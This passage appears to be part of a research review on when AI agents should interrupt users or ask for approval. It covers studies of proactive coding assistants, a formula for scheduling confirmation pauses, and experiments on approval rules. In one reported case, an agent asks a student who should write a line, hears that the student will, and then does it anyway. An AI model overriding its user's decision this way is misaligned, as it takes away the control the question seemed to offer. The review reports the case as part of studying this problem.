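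None of these interruptions came from an agent asking for approval. For approval requests, the obvious trait to consider is desire for control, which Burger and Cooper developed a personality scale to measure in 1979. In an appendix to *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li and colleagues say they expect people high in this trait to want a less autonomous agent, which would mean more confirmation requests. They label all their links between traits and settings as expectations, and they cite no study that tested this one.

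The expectation is plausible, but the opposite could also be true. A confirmation request gives users control over the action but takes away some control over their attention, so someone who hates losing control might prefer to set firm rules once and not be asked again. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) with an agent that posted in a group chat for its user. People felt more control over their personal information when the agent asked for approval only on sensitive messages than when it asked about every message. This result is about people in general, though, and may not hold for those with the strongest desire for control.

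The need for cognitive closure is the wish for a firm answer. Webster and Kruglanski measured it as a trait in 1994 and found that students high in it asked for less information before judging a job candidate. Li and colleagues therefore expect users high in it to prefer an agent that fills in missing details itself or asks all its clarifying questions in a single round. Judging a job candidate is very different from using an agent, so the finding may not apply. The prediction also covers only clarifying questions, and someone who dislikes open questions might still be glad to approve a finished plan.

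The evidence on people's sensitivity to an agent's autonomy comes from a study of agents, but imagined ones. In *Utilitarian or Relational?*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2021) described two agents to 309 people: an efficient tool that used only essential data, and a companion that drew on all kinds of data to give personal advice. The researchers analysed the written reasons of the 199 people with a clear preference, of whom 130 chose the tool. Many of those who chose it did not want to hand over decisions, and one feared losing the ability to judge independently. People who chose the companion were happier to let it decide.

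In these answers, people who valued speed and accuracy also tended to want the final decision, so an agent that never asks may not suit them. The two descriptions differed in privacy and predictability as well as autonomy, so the answers can't isolate the effect of any one. Kim and colleagues did not develop a scale for the sensitivity or ask how often an agent should check in.

| Trait | Evidence | Tested on preferences about agents? |
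|---|---|---|
| Aversion to work messages | Predicted how interrupted people felt by a workplace agent (Liao and colleagues) | Yes, for unrequested contact |
| Sensitivity to an agent's autonomy | Recurred in 199 people's reasons for preferring an imagined agent (Kim and colleagues) | In part, with no scale and no question about frequency |
| Desire for control | An established personality scale | No, only expected to matter |
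| Need for cognitive closure | Went with seeking less information about a job candidate | No, only expected to matter |
| Need for personal structure | Went with faster work under interruption (Mark and colleagues) | No |
| Big Five traits | Went with speed of response to phone notifications, in 11 people (Mehrotra and colleagues) | No |

Studies of how traits relate to other software preferences have had mixed results, which give no reason to assume that the untested links hold. In the studies that Li and colleagues review, personality did not predict how long people wanted a voice assistant's replies to be, and a scale for how hard people search for the best option predicted nothing about their use of a film recommender. In a music recommender, explanations of the songs raised the confidence of people with little liking for effortful thinking and lowered that of people with a strong liking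 for it.

### The person and the moment

How much an interruption bothers someone depends on both the person and the situation, as does how much confirmation they want. A rating of an interruption combines how much the person usually minds being interrupted, how bad the moment would be for anyone, and how bad it is for this person in particular.

In Mehrotra and colleagues' data, people rated notifications as more disruptive when they were doing something complex (a rank correlation of 0.48). Notifications were most disruptive at work and in the middle or near the end of a task, and least disruptive when people were idle or just starting something. The correlation pools ratings from different people, so it partly reflects people who give high ratings to everything. People clicked on 54% of the notifications they called disruptive, mostly because the content was useful or important.

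Liao and colleagues' finding about work messages is evidence that people also differ in how much interruptions usually bother them. The evidence that moments affect people differently comes mainly from the two filmed workers and the different signals BusyBody found for its four users. One of Kapoor and Horvitz's participants noticed that the questions were less annoying whenever life in general was less stressful, a pattern that a system watching windows and calendars would easily miss.

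No one has yet measured how much the disruptiveness of an interruption depends on the person and how much on the moment. Doing so requires many ratings from each of many people, at randomly chosen moments, and an analysis that accounts for which ratings came from the same person. Mehrotra and colleagues had at least 14 ratings from each of 20 people, enough for a rough estimate, but they analysed the ratings as if each came from a different person.

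An agent can hold a request until the user is less likely to be busy, and the benefit of waiting depends on the person. With the invented prices above, waiting until the chance that the user is busy falls from 90% to 10% cuts the cost of a pop-up from $4.60 to $1.40 for Ruth, and from 45 cents to 5 cents for Owen. If the delay costs a dollar because a client is waiting for an answer, the agent should hold Ruth's request and send Owen's at once.

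## Programmers' reactions to assistants that speak up unasked

Most research on interruption used phone calls, pop-ups and notifications. Programming assistants that offer help unasked are closer to agents, because the AI system itself interrupts and its message concerns the user's current work. Researchers have tested these assistants with students doing set tasks and with professionals working on their own projects.

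An offer of help interrupts a developer as much as a confirmation request does, but it doesn't protect them from a mistake. In the terms used for LookOut, an offer is worth pB − c. The formula leaves out L, the loss from a wrong action, because a developer who ignores an offer loses only the offered help. Suppose any interruption is a burden of 4 units. If there is a 30% chance that a developer wants some code tidied, and the benefit would be 10, offering to do it is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the assistant should stay silent. If the assistant is 90% sure that the same developer wants it to delete a database table, and a wrong deletion would do 100 units of harm, asking first prevents an expected loss of 10. That outweighs the interruption, so the assistant should ask. Studies of unrequested help are therefore evidence about how much interruptions bother people, but they can't show how many approvals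 an agent should seek.

### How often to offer help

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; first released in October 2024) reports an experiment with 65 students. Each spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unasked. The second assistant could read the student's code. When the student had been idle for five seconds, it showed three one-line suggestions in the chat panel, and the student could open them for details. It waited at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. If the student's program crashed, the assistant immediately offered help with the error.

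Each student tried one of three versions. "Suggest" worked as described. "Suggest and Preview" could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code. "Persistent Suggest" had no preview, left five seconds between rounds instead of 20, showed five suggestions instead of three, and lacked some of the others' prompts.

| Version | Students who preferred it to plain chat | Gain in tests passed, compared with plain chat |
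|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 90% | 18% |
| Suggest and Preview | 80% | 12.1% |
| Persistent Suggest | 47% | 11.6% |

The persistent version improved students' work about as much as the preview version did, but far fewer students liked it. A designer who measured only completed work would have missed this difference. Mark and colleagues' email experiment showed a similar split between speed and stress.

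Bui and Evangelopoulos cite the gap between 90% and 47% in support of assistants that take account of what the developer is doing. The comparison is weak evidence because the persistent version differed in three ways at once. The plain chat assistant also couldn't see the student's code, so some students may have preferred the others for that reason alone. One student called plain chat "pretty useless" because it knew nothing about the task.

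Students who disliked the persistent version called it distracting and annoying, and one said it drew attention away from the answers they had asked for. Across all versions, some students found the suggestions irrelevant or were used to ordinary chat. Those who liked unrequested help said it saved them from working out what to ask, or caught errors they hadn't thought to ask about.

Only 47% of students preferred the assistant to plain chat, so they disagreed about the same tool. With roughly 20 students per version, the true share could be from about a quarter to two-thirds. Several students asked for a way to turn the suggestions off or change how often they appeared. One found them useful only some of the time, so a setting fixed on the first day would not have suited that student.

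Chen and colleagues tested whether some groups gained more than others from unrequested help. Skill in Python and experience with AI tools made no significant difference. Women gained more than men (p = 0.04), but gender was one of three factors tested in a small sample. The analysis covered work completed, so it doesn't show who minded the interruptions most.

### Codellaborator as partner and nuisance

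Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, built a code editor called Codellaborator, whose agent could send messages and edit the code unasked. Six events prompted the agent to look at the code and decide whether to step in:

- The programmer did nothing for 30 seconds.
- The programmer finished a block of code.
- The programmer ran the program.
- The programmer pasted more than one line.
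- The programmer wrote a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores.
- The programmer kept a piece of code selected for 15 seconds.

If the programmer ignored the agent, it waited longer before speaking up the next time, by 30 seconds after a pause and 15 seconds after a selection. This is a crude way to adapt the threshold for speaking up to each programmer.

Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, one with each of three versions of the assistant. PromptOnly responded only to chat messages and comments. CodeGhost reacted to all six events but did not show where in the code it was working. The full Codellaborator added a visible cursor for the agent, a bubble describing what it was doing, and conversations attached to particular lines. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

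| | PromptOnly | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| How disruptive it was | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| How much it felt like a tool rather than a partner | 5.67 | 4.17 | 3.61 |
| How aware the student was of the agent's actions | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Seconds to take in each response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Students felt more like they were working with a partner when the agent took the initiative, but they also felt more disrupted. Both reactions probably arose because an agent that joins in uninvited behaves more like a colleague. The visible cursor and other signals may have reduced the disruption, but the difference between CodeGhost and Codellaborator was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Students took in each response faster when the agent was proactive, but they did not finish the tasks sooner.

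The agent stepped in unasked 398 times. Students engaged with it 212 times and ignored it 138 times. The other 48 times, they looked at what it had done, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. They engaged most often when it stepped in after they had pasted code (73%), written a comment (69%) or run the program (67%). When it spoke up at the end of a block of code, they ignored it about half the time, often because it had only praised the code and offered further help.

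Pu and colleagues report that 18 of 55 disruptions happened while students were writing new code, more than at any other stage. But 38% of all exchanges with the agent also took place then, so disruptions amounted to only about 5% of exchanges at that stage. The rate was under 2% for debugging and about 11% across the remaining stages, such as planning, reading and tidying, excluding refactoring (restructuring code that already works). These rates are rough because they include exchanges that the students started, but they don't suggest that writing new code is the worst time to interrupt.

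Students who used the same version often disagreed. Three welcomed help after a program error, while two opposed it, fearing that the agent would introduce more errors and make debugging harder. Eight said the agent's visible presence helped them follow its work, and four found it distracting. Students' disruption ratings also varied more for the full version, which took the initiative, than for PromptOnly (standard deviations of 1.86 and 1.15).

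Some of the disagreement arose because people meant different things by the same action. One student wrote comments as private notes and did not want the agent to treat them as instructions. Some selected code just to focus on it. Students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, although the designers had treated idleness as a sign of low mental effort. A better model could judge more accurately whether the code needs help, but it would still need to learn what a pause means for a particular person.

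Both experiments used models that are now outdated. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Pu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Current coding agents should make fewer irrelevant suggestions, which would reduce one of the main complaints in *Need Help?*. They may not reduce the other complaint, about disruption, because even a good suggestion can break someone's concentration.

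### Developers working on their own code

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called ProAIDE for five days while professional developers did their ordinary work. They built it into Fleet, a code editor from the software company JetBrains, where it offered to improve the quality of the developer's code at three moments. They published the results in January 2026 but collected the data in May and June 2025, so this study also predates the current models.

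| When ProAIDE offered help | Offers | Developer opened the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed code, which saves a finished piece of work | 155 | 52% |
| After the developer gave the AI an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one compared them to advertising. They opened 52% of the offers that followed a commit, when a piece of work is finished and the developer is already thinking about its quality. They may not have used every suggestion they opened.

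Kuo and colleagues give no rates for individual developers. A few people who commit often and like suggestions could account for much of the 52%. The number of computers in use fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth, so engagement may have stayed steady because those who disliked the offers had left. Since the usage data were anonymous, the researchers couldn't match them with the survey answers of the 15 developers who completed the study.

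Developers wanted different things from the same feature. One wanted ProAIDE to review every commit automatically, while another sometimes found its offers unnecessary and resented having to dismiss them. Some wanted detailed comments, and others wanted no explanation at all.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, studied how long an assistant should wait before showing an inline suggestion, the grey text that offers to complete what a developer is typing. Nine programmers in a university research setting used the assistant in their own work over two months. With no delay, they accepted 4.9% of suggestions. With a fixed delay of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, they accepted 15.4%. In the last phase, the assistant waited less when a programmer had recently accepted more suggestions and longer when they had accepted fewer, and acceptance rose to 18.6%.

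Of the 13.7-percentage-point gain, 10.5 points came with a delay that ignored individual differences, and only 3.2 came with the personal adjustment. But that adjustment could move the delay only between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds while someone was writing code, so it could hardly have suited a person who wanted no suggestions at all. The phases also ran one after another, and because the figures pool all nine programmers, we can't tell whether the adjustment helped everyone a little or a few people a lot.

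The best evidence on individuals comes from *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared accepted and rejected inline suggestions among about 66,000 shown to 113 developers at one company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share over the previous week. Suggestion length, time of day and whether it was a working day made no appreciable difference.

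A developer's past acceptance rate may reflect how much they like being helped, or how well the model handles their work. Acceptance also varied with the project's own history, which fits the second explanation. The study does not show that timing is unimportant. Inline suggestions all arrive while someone is typing, so these moments differ less from one another than a commit does from a rejected edit. Jiang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how busy anyone was.

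Kuo and colleagues compared moments and Jiang and colleagues compared people, but none of these field studies reports how each person responded at each kind of moment. Without that data, it is unclear whether developers broadly agree on good moments for an assistant to speak up and differ only in how much help they want.

### When the assistant asks before it acts

ProAIDE and Codellaborator also sometimes asked for approval, so they provide a little direct evidence about confirmation. An early version of ProAIDE opened its chat panel by itself. The JetBrains developers who tried it found this intrusive, and one expected "some confirmation" first. The designers then added a small pop-up that waited for the developer to agree.

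In the field study, one developer praised the confirmation buttons. Another, who resented dismissing unnecessary offers, wanted the assistant to go straight to the chat after a failed edit "without even asking me". Like user B in the LookOut example, this developer wanted fewer offers and fewer confirmation requests.

Pu and colleagues told their agent to make clear whether it was acting or waiting for approval, so it often asked students to confirm whose turn it was. Students liked having a clear chance to approve or stop it, but some had to confirm trivial steps, such as renaming a variable. Once, the agent asked who should deal with a line of code. The student said they would write it, but the agent replied "Great I'll do it" and went ahead, so the question interrupted the student without giving them any control.

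In *Personality-Driven AI Agents*, Garg, M and DeLaPena (2026) had fourteen professional developers do the same refactoring task with three versions of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now outdated. The versions differed partly in how much they asked. The "Cautious Guardian" proposed one low-risk change, warned of what could go wrong, asked how much risk the developer would accept and waited for direction. It asked an average of 3.4 questions per session. The "Decision Builder" offered two or three options, confidently recommended one and asked an average of 1.7 questions. The version with no added personality asked 1.9.

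Seven developers preferred the Decision Builder, three the Cautious Guardian and one the plain version. One had no clear preference, and two rated all three poorly. The average ratings for trust, helpfulness and efficiency did not differ significantly, even though developers disagreed about the agents. Four thought the Decision Builder's confidence was reckless, and three thought the Cautious Guardian's thoroughness was excessive.

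The two personalities also differed in tone, in the number of options and in how much they said about risk, so a preference for one isn't necessarily a preference about being asked. The split may partly be chance too. If the 11 developers with a clear favourite had each picked at random, a split at least as uneven as seven, three and one would occur about one time in ten. The developers' reasons make pure chance less likely, but each developer tried each agent only once. The same developers would have to compare the agents again on other tasks to show whether these preferences last.

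## An experiment on where an agent should pause in a long task

The assistants in those experiments worked beside a programmer who could see each change as it appeared. An agent that books a trip or fills a shopping cart may take a dozen steps alone, and one early mistake can spoil every later step. LookOut's thresholds don't cover this, because they apply to one decision at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Jieyu Zhou and colleagues calculated where in a chain of steps an agent should pause for confirmation, and tested the schedule with 48 people.

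### How people find and fix an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use, three agents then on the market. The tasks were planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Each person checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four.

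When something went wrong, people usually went through the same cycle:

- **Confirm.** The user compares the final screen with what they wanted.
- **Diagnose.** If it looks wrong, the user goes back to the beginning and reads through the steps until they find the first bad one.
- **Correct.** The user tells the agent how to fix that step.
- **Redo.** The user waits while the agent repeats the work from that step on.

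Participants confirmed the result in all 40 runs, looked for an error in 35 and corrected the agent in 33. Two people who knew Overcooked well jumped to the key moments of the game instead of reading every step, and in two invoice runs the user downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it by hand. In five runs the user missed an error. Two of these were hotel bookings, where people could reasonably disagree about whether choosing a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake.

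Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent let them take over the screen whenever they liked, but six said they didn't know when to look. One would rather have done the job themselves than check every step. The participants therefore wanted the agent to choose when they should check.

### Calculating where to pause

Zhou and colleagues judged a schedule of pauses by how much time the user needs to get the whole task done correctly. Let c be the seconds a user takes to confirm, d the seconds to diagnose one step and r the seconds the agent takes to redo one step. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next pause after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

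T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and V(j) is the expected time still to come after step j if the agent chooses its later pauses as well as possible.

The user always spends c seconds confirming. If nothing has gone wrong, only V(j) remains. If the first error was at step m, the user reads m − i steps to find it, waits while the agent redoes steps m to j, and carries on from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. The full version also includes the time the user spends correcting the agent, but Zhou and colleagues drop that term when they solve for the pauses because the user has to correct every error, whenever it is found.

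The solution works backwards from the end of the task. V is zero after the last step has passed its check, because nothing remains to be done. The solution then calculates V for each earlier step in turn, back to the first. This takes much less computing than comparing every schedule, since a 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules but only 136 pairs of i and j.

In an example task with two steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.9, diagnosing takes 1 second per step and redoing takes 10. In the first case, the user confirms in 1 second.

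Once this user has verified step 1, the only choice left is to check step 2. That takes 1 second, plus a 10% chance of spending 1 second on diagnosis and 10 on the redo and then being back in the same position:

V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 10 + V(1)), so V(1) = 2.1 / 0.9 = 2.33

At the start of the task there are two options. If the agent pauses after step 1, the expected time x satisfies

x = 1 + 0.9 × 2.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 10 + x), so x = 4.67

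If it pauses only at the end, the first error may be at step 1 (probability 0.1) or at step 2 (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09):

x = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 20 + x) + 0.09 × (2 + 10 + 2.33), so x = 4.88

Both calculations assume that the user keeps the same option after an error. The table also includes a user who needs 5 seconds to confirm.

| Time to confirm | Checking after each step | Checking only at the end |
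|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.67 seconds | 4.88 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 13.56 seconds | 9.77 seconds |

The agent and the task are the same for both users, but the faster one should check after each step and the slower one only at the end. For any two-step task in which both steps succeed with probability p, the pause in the middle saves time if

**c < (1 − p)(r + pd) / p**

which in this example is about 1.2 seconds.

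Suppose Owen is faster than Ruth because he glances at the screen while she compares it with her client's instructions. The time-saving schedule then pauses more often for Owen, who hates being asked, than for Ruth, who wants to see everything. Ruth has good reason to object, because the formula counts only time. If step 1 sends an email to a client, redoing the step won't unsend it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also counting the money, emotional harm and risk involved in an error, and making some confirmations mandatory before high-stakes actions.

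The formula also counts the time the agent spends redoing steps as the user's time, which suits someone who sits and watches. If Owen answers email while the agent works, r is close to zero for him, and the pause in the middle is worthwhile only if he can confirm in a tenth of a second.

The time calculation also assumes that a check always finds the error, but the eight people in the first study missed errors in five of 40 runs. If a user catches only half the errors at the middle pause and finds the rest at the end, the pause has to be about half as long to be worth making. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught many more defects on some tasks than on others. The time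 calculation would give people like this fewer pauses, because each pause catches fewer errors, even though their agents' errors do more damage.

### What happened with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent, so that every participant would see the same errors at the same speed. The tasks were shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and Overcooked (16 steps). For the calculation, they assumed, based on runs of real agents, that each step succeeded 87.5% of the time in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in Overcooked. At those rates, the agent would finish a whole task without an error about one time in three.

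Each of the 48 participants, recruited from a university community, did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated pauses and once with a check only at the end. The two runs had different content, such as office supplies in one and fitness equipment in the other, but the error came at the same place. The researchers varied the order of tasks and schedules from person to person. Each participant also had one run without an error, so they wouldn't always expect one.

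Pauses cut the average time for a task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%. The saving was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. It depended heavily on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Effect of pauses on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

An agent that doesn't pause builds all its remaining work on an early error. If the error comes late, there is little to redo, and any earlier pauses have only taken up time.

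The time saved by pausing varied widely. The average saving was 35.84 seconds over 144 pairs of runs (t = 5.52), which implies a standard deviation of about 78 seconds. If the savings followed a bell curve, pauses made the task slower in roughly a third of the pairs. Some of the variation comes from the position of the error and some from differences between people, and the published figures don't separate the two.

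Users probably wouldn't save 13.54% in practice either. All the paired runs contained an error, but at the assumed success rates about a third of real runs would have none, and pauses can only slow those down. The experiment also spread its errors over early, middle and late steps, whereas in real use the first error tends to come early. With 16 steps that each succeed 93% of the time, the first error is about twice as likely to fall in the first five steps as in the last five. Earlier errors would increase the saving from pauses, so it's hard to say whether the true figure is higher or lower.

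Across both schedules, the agent's work took 78% of the time, confirming took 13% and diagnosing took 9%. Pauses increased the time spent confirming, but reduced the time spent diagnosing by 17% and redoing by 22%. So a large part of the benefit is shorter waiting, which matters much less to someone who has other work to do meanwhile.

### The people who didn't want the pauses

Afterwards, 39 participants said they preferred the pauses, seven preferred checking only at the end and two had no preference. Most agreed that pauses reduced errors (81%) and saved time (71%), and 77% disagreed that the pauses had disrupted them. This is strong support, but the participants had nothing else to do during the study, so the pauses didn't interrupt other work.

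Zhou and colleagues don't describe the seven people who preferred confirming at the end, or say whether pauses had cost them time. They may have been slow confirmers, like the 5-second user above, or had more late errors than other people. They may have had more experience of agents (of the 48 participants, 13 called themselves advanced users and seven had never used an agent). They may also dislike being asked, even when it saves time. An agent ought to treat these people differently. It can give slow confirmers fewer pauses and expect their preference to last, but someone who had bad luck with late errors might change their mind the following week.

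People's preferences also depended on the task. One participant wanted frequent checks for something elaborate like planning a trip, but a single check at the end for adding groceries to a cart. Many participants considered the shopping task trivial, but agents often failed at it, and people were frustrated when the simulated agent did. Shopping was also where pauses saved the largest share of time. Telling users how often the agent fails at shopping would be a simple way to bring their preferences closer to what saves them time.

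Another participant compared the agent to a new employee, whose work they would check at intermediate stages until the employee had done the job correctly several times. Someone like this might no longer want pauses after a month. Similarly, the software engineers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) differed in when and how they oversaw their agents, and they watched more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had.

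The calculation can account for this kind of change if the agent keeps updating its estimate of its own success rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and then counting successes and failures in use. If the starting estimate counts as nine successes and one failure (90%), ten more successes raise it to 19 out of 20 (95%), and the agent pauses less often. The estimate can also vary by step. In one simulation, they set the success rate at 90% for the early steps, 75% for four steps in the middle and 95% for the rest, and the schedule placed more of its pauses among the middle four.

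### Using one person's timings for everyone

Zhou and colleagues used average times for how long people take to confirm and diagnose, so none of the 48 participants had a schedule based on their own speed. They estimated these averages from a pilot study with ten other people and updated them after every five to ten participants. They say both timings could be personalized by starting from the population average and adjusting as the agent sees more of the user, but they left this to later work because it needs more data than a 15-minute session provides.

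In the two-step example, one user takes 1 second to confirm and the other takes 5. The average is 3 seconds, and someone who confirms in 3 seconds should check only at the end. If both users do this, the slower one has the best schedule and the faster one loses about 0.2 seconds. If both check after each step instead, the slower one loses 3.8 seconds. An average can therefore be a good compromise, as long as it errs towards fewer pauses for people who find them slow.

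For longer tasks in which errors are rare, the best number of steps between pauses is approximately

√(2c / ((1 − p)(d + r)))

Longer gaps between pauses save confirmation time, but when an error occurs, the user has to read through about half the work done in the gap and the agent has to redo about half of it. The best gap grows with the square root of confirmation time, so a user who takes four times as long to confirm should have pauses only twice as far apart. If the agent instead pauses as often as it would for the average person, the time spent on confirming and repairing errors goes up by about 25%, which is worth avoiding but less than a fourfold difference in speed might suggest.

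Zhou and colleagues' simulations also suggest that small errors in the schedule don't matter much. They compared their schedule with ones that placed pauses at random, running each 5,000 times. Random schedules with too few or too many pauses wasted a lot of time, but those with the right number did almost as well as the calculated schedule. An agent fitting its pauses to one person could therefore concentrate on how many to make.

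*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for automatic checks of an agent's work. The rule holds only if part of the effort of each check is fixed, regardless of how much there is to review. If the effort is purely proportional to the number of steps, it is best to check every step. When a person does the checking, some of the effort is fixed and some grows with the amount to review. In Zhou and colleagues' study, each confirmation took 38% less time with pauses than at the end, because there was less to review. The fixed part is the effort of turning to the agent and remembering what it was doing. This is small for someone who is watching the agent and large for Ruth when she is concentrating on a contract, so she might do better with a few long reviews than with many short ones.

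### When almost every step succeeds

The success rates in the study came from 2025 agents, and agents have since become more reliable. The best schedule depends heavily on reliability. Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate of each step in a 16-step image-editing task from 60% to 99%. Up to 70%, the best schedule has a pause after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of pauses falls quickly, and at 99% only the check at the end remains.

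The same happens in the two-step example. At a success rate of 99%, a pause in the middle saves time only if the user can confirm within about 0.11 seconds, which is faster than anyone can. A user who takes 1 second to confirm should check after each step at a 90% success rate, but at 99% that takes 2.24 seconds on average, compared with 1.35 for a single check at the end. Fast and slow users should therefore both check only at the end.

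But people will give more reliable agents longer tasks, and the differences between users return when a task is long enough. The table applies the approximation above with the timings from Zhou and colleagues' image-editing simulation (3 seconds to diagnose a step and 10 to redo it). They assumed that a user takes 10 seconds to confirm. The last column is for an invented user who takes 40.

| Success rate per step | Steps between pauses, 10 seconds to confirm | Steps between pauses, 40 seconds to confirm |
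|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 39 | 78 |
| 99.99% | 124 | 248 |

In a task of 100 steps, the two users should have about eight and four checks, respectively, at 99%, while one check at the end is enough for both at 99.99%. In a task of 1,000 steps at 99.99%, they should again have about eight and four.

All of this concerns time. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time may still need to ask before it deletes a folder, because a wrong deletion could do so much harm. As agents improve, the pauses that save time will disappear from short tasks, and those that remain will mostly prevent serious harm. Zhou and colleagues' experiment wasn't designed to measure how many of those pauses a person wants, which is a separate question from how fast they can read a screenshot.

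### Asking about every message or only the sensitive ones

An agent can also make fewer requests by asking only about certain kinds of action. In *Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Scripted software played the colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, each participant gave the researchers three facts that the agent could use and three that they didn't want the others in the chat to know, such as a difficulty at work.

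One group approved or edited every message before the agent sent it. In another, the agent sent most messages by itself but held any that a separate AI model flagged as sensitive. A third group could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent knew all six facts, only the three harmless ones, or nothing about the user. Each of the nine combinations had 50 participants.

When the agent knew everything, people who approved only the flagged messages trusted it more than people who approved every message, by 0.49 points on a 7-point scale. They also felt more in control, which is surprising because they had less control. People who could only watch trusted the agent about as much as people who approved everything. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which constantly having to approve things tired people out.

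The advantage vanished when the agent had no secrets to reveal. Their regression results imply the following differences between approving only flagged messages and approving all of them:

| What the agent knew about the user | Difference in trust | Difference in privacy concern |
|---|---|---|
| All six facts, including the secrets | +0.49 | −0.79 |
| Only the three harmless facts | −0.23 | −0.06 |
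| Nothing | −0.10 | +1.03 |

The two negative figures for trust are too small to tell apart from zero. The rise in privacy concern in the last row is large, and the paper doesn't explain it. In this experiment, people trusted an agent more when it asked less if it was handling information they cared about and asked them at the right moments. These results don't show that people always trust an agent more when it asks less.

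Higher trust also didn't mean better protection. Every participant whose agent knew the secrets saw it put at least one into a message, but 37% of these participants said afterwards that the messages had contained nothing sensitive. Among the 50 who approved every message, 31 noticed sensitive content and 30 of those removed some of it. Among the 50 who approved only flagged messages, 34 noticed it and 28 removed some. The second group handled fewer requests and was about as well protected. But in each group at least 20 people removed nothing, even though the messages contained facts they had marked as private a few minutes earlier.

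People within each group also differed. Someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge of AI trusted the agent 0.37 points more, compared with a 0.49-point effect from changing the approval rule. Men, people without a university degree, and people with a stronger sense of control over their own lives were less worried about privacy. Together, everything the researchers measured, including the agent's design, accounted for only about 23% of the variation in trust.

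These figures show who trusted the agent more in general, but not who would rather approve every message, because each participant tried only one approval rule and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether its effect depended on a person's traits. The researchers suggest that when an agent hands over control could be tailored to each person. That seems sensible, but their results don't yet show how much anyone would gain.

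### Approving each action of an everyday assistant

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, and some had to approve, comment on or replace each action before the assistant went on. Others did both or neither. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and all bookings and payments were simulated.

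Li and colleagues noted in their review that approving each action felt like more effort, didn't change trust, and left people less confident about the outcome. The table shows how often the task ended correctly for participants who couldn't edit the plan.

| Task | Assistant alone | User approved each action |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% |
| Paying off a credit card | 78% | 72% |
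| Booking a television repair | 44% | 42% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 89% |
| Booking flights | 98% | 91% |
| Exchanging currency | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 54% | 53% |

Approval made a clear difference only for the trip to Japan. The assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and an attentive user could replace it. More than three-quarters of those who approved each action still ended up with a wrong result. In the currency task, the plan had combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one. Participants could approve or change that action but could not add the missing one. A confirmation request protects people only if they can spot the problem and fix it with the options on the screen.

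Letting people edit the plan sometimes made the results worse. For the alarms, the assistant's original plan was perfect, but the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when users could edit the plan and the assistant then ran it unchecked. Zhou and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this risk because it assumes that a user's intervention always fixes the problem.

He and colleagues found larger differences between people than between designs. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' trust in the assistant averaged 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.01. A person's general readiness to trust automation (rank correlation 0.70) predicted their trust in this assistant much better than the approval rule did. More trusting people were also somewhat worse at telling when the assistant had got a task right (−0.17), so the people happiest without confirmation requests may be slightly more likely to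 need them.

Trust may depend more on whether an agent's behaviour fits the person than on how often it asks. In a study by Oh and colleagues, participants' trust fell sharply after a single intervention that didn't match the degree of involvement they expected. The experiment by He and colleagues gave each participant one fixed rule for all six tasks, which may have suited some and irritated others without changing average trust.

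Participants' comments fit this explanation. One found the plans far too detailed and didn't see why people needed to read them as long as the job got done. Others wanted an additional check at each step. Among the 124 people who had to deal with each action, 114 changed or commented on at least one, and together they specified their own action 445 times. The other ten approved everything. They may have read every request and found nothing to change, or they may have clicked "Proceed" without reading, and we can't determine which from the published counts.

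## What Claude Code users approve, skip and interrupt

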